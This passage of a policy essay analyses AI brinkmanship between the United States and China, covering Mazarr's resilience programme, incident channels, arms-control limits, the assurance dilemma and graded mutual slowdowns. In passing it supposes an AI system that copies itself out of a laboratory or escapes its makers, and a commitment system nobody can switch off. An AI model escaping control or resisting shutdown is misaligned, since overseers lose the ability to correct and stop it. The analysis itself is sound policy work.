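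AI might also help states bind themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that autonomous agents could carry out agreed actions under complex conditions, but warns that the ability to make commitments can create new risks. A government could use the same technology to commit itself to a threat. For example, an AI system could keep a dangerous project running until a rival gave in. If nobody could switch that system off, it would come close to Schelling's black box.

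### Mazarr's programme

Mazarr thinks the fear of sudden domination is exaggerated. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others, so no single moment would let one country subjugate the other. He calls his programme "Resilient Equilibrium" and gives it four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists making biological weapons, and show restraint in using new capabilities.
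- **Intelligence.** Each side learns as much as it can about the other's progress, watches for signs of misuse or loss of control, and improves its ability to identify attackers.
- **Keeping up.** The United States continues to invest in AI so that it does not fall far behind and act out of desperation.
- **Resilience.** Each country protects its infrastructure, disperses its AI facilities and prepares to keep working through disruption. An attacker then cannot expect to escape retaliation.

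Mazarr admits that promises alone would be too weak, because the two countries trust each other so little, but he thinks they could be a basis for further confidence-building. He centres the programme on resilience because he expects AI to bring a growing series of separate dangers, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, rather than one sudden shift in power. Resilience also partly makes up for the weakness of promises, because a country that can withstand an attack has less need to believe its rival's assurances. A country can also start building resilience without waiting for a treaty.

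The strongest objection to Mazarr's programme is that both sides would keep racing. The programme addresses the fear of a surprise attack but sets no agreed limit on the speed of AI development. He includes work on alignment and control under resilience, but a country that can survive power cuts and cyberattacks might still not survive a superintelligence that escapes its makers. His programme is therefore a better answer to the risk of war than to the shared risk that AI brinkmanship would exploit. It also depends on leaders agreeing that progress will be gradual, and Mazarr acknowledges that they could act dangerously if they expected a sudden defeat.

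### Preventing misreadings without inviting risks

The incident channel that the United States and China have agreed to set up could keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The two countries could also agree on warning signs that would lead to immediate talks, such as an AI system copying itself out of a laboratory. If they chose these signs in advance, officials would not have to argue about definitions during an emergency.

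Precise warning signs share a drawback with "redlines", which are statements of what will trigger retaliation. Mueller points out that a rival that knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it, whereas a vaguer threat might keep it further away. Similarly, a government that promised to consult its rival only about training runs above a certain size could keep its own runs just below that size.

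A channel that makes crises safer might also encourage leaders to take more risks. In the earlier invented example, each round of refusal carried a 2 per cent chance of disaster, or 9.6 per cent over five rounds. If better communication halved the chance per round to 1 per cent, leaders could hold out for ten rounds at the same total risk. Nalebuff's finding that total risk does not depend on how quickly danger grows suggests that, in theory, they would hold out for the extra rounds.

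But his result applies to leaders who see the risk and are using it to get something. A channel is useful if an accident happens when neither side is making a demand. It also helps leaders who have underestimated the danger, because accurate information may persuade them to stop sooner. The objection is strongest against using the channel to manage deliberate brinkmanship, which neither government appears to be practising now.

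### Why AI resists arms control

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" where traditional arms control will not work. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. To check what an AI system is for, inspectors would need to see its code, training data and uses, which could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Nuclear inspections are less intrusive because an inspector who visits a power station learns little about the country's conventional forces.

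Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They think devices vetted by both sides could confirm that an AI project complied without revealing its secrets. Much of that technology does not exist yet, so Vaynman and Volpe's objection is stronger today than it might be in ten years. It is also weaker against a simple limit on the number of chips, which inspectors could check without reading anyone's code.

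Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easy to recognize instead of limiting AI itself. An "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies, would set common standards. Military systems might have to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware and make decisions that auditors could follow. Other countries would have to adopt the standards to get military AI or security guarantees from the members.

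In the past, governments have made weapons easier to recognize, sometimes by accident. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. They later put the missiles in remote underground silos to protect them but kept launching space rockets from above ground, so observers could tell the two apart.

Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of markets. American chemical companies took part in the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

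However, a label on military AI would not slow down a civilian laboratory, and a civilian system could be the one that escapes control. Vaynman and Volpe also say that states would be willing to cooperate only if any advantage from cheating would be small and short-lived, and if reaching AGI first would not let a state eliminate its adversaries. A cartel is therefore most likely to work if AI gives nobody a decisive strategic advantage. Governments that expect AI to give such an advantage have the most reason to attempt brinkmanship and the least reason to trust a cartel.

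### When one concession leads to another demand

Giving in to a state that races recklessly may end the current crisis but lead to another, because that state has learned that recklessness works, and other governments may learn the same. The threatened state can foresee this, which makes it harder to coerce.

In the earlier invented example, accepting limits on its AI project cost the defender 10 points and disaster cost it 100, so its critical risk was 10 per cent. Now suppose that each concession leads to another equal demand with probability *s*, and that the defender would concede every time. The expected cost of the first concession is then

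10 + 10*s* + 10*s*² + … = 10 / (1 − *s*)

| Chance that a concession leads to another demand | Expected cost of conceding | Defender's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 20% |
| 80% | 50 | 50% |
| 90% | 100 | 100% |

At 90 per cent, conceding is as bad as disaster and no threat will work. A coercer that wants only one concession therefore needs to prove it will not come back for more. In a 2024 article that Mueller cites, the political scientist Reid Pauly calls the problem of making such assurances believable the "assurance dilemma".

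A state that refused every demand would avoid rewarding coercion, but it would have to bear the danger of each crisis until its rival gave up. If it decides to concede something, it should avoid giving up anything that would weaken it in the next crisis. After Kennedy removed missiles from Turkey, the United States still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. A state that closed a leading AI laboratory, however, might never catch up.

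### Slowing down at the same time

If both sides step back at the same time, instead of one conceding alone, each leader can tell the public that the other side moved too, so neither has to appear beaten. And if they divide the bargain into ten equal steps and one side cheats, the other loses about a tenth of what it would have lost by conceding everything at once. Mueller adds that rewards tend to work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Access to rented computing power would suit this better than a delivery of chips, because the provider could cut it off. But neither side could take back what the other had learned in the meantime, and each would have less future cooperation to lose by cheating as the last step approached.

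Equal steps back can still reward a coercer that sped up to have something to give away. Suppose State A and State B each do ten large training runs a year, and A doubles its number to put pressure on B. If the two then agree to halve their runs, A goes from twenty back to ten, while B drops from ten to five.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pressure | 10 | 10 |
| During the pressure | 20 | 10 |
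| Both halve their current number | 10 | 5 |
| Both halve their original number | 5 | 5 |

If A has doubled its numbers during a crisis and both sides then halve their current numbers, A returns to where it started while B makes a one-sided concession. If they measure the cuts from pre-crisis levels instead, A gains nothing by having sped up. Both sides would need reliable records of those levels, which is a reason to begin exchanging information while relations are calm.

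A coercer that also fears the race may accept equal cuts from the earlier level. A coercer that would rather race while its rival does not, as in the game of chicken, will refuse equal cuts, and the rival will have to decide whether to give in to its demands or keep resisting.
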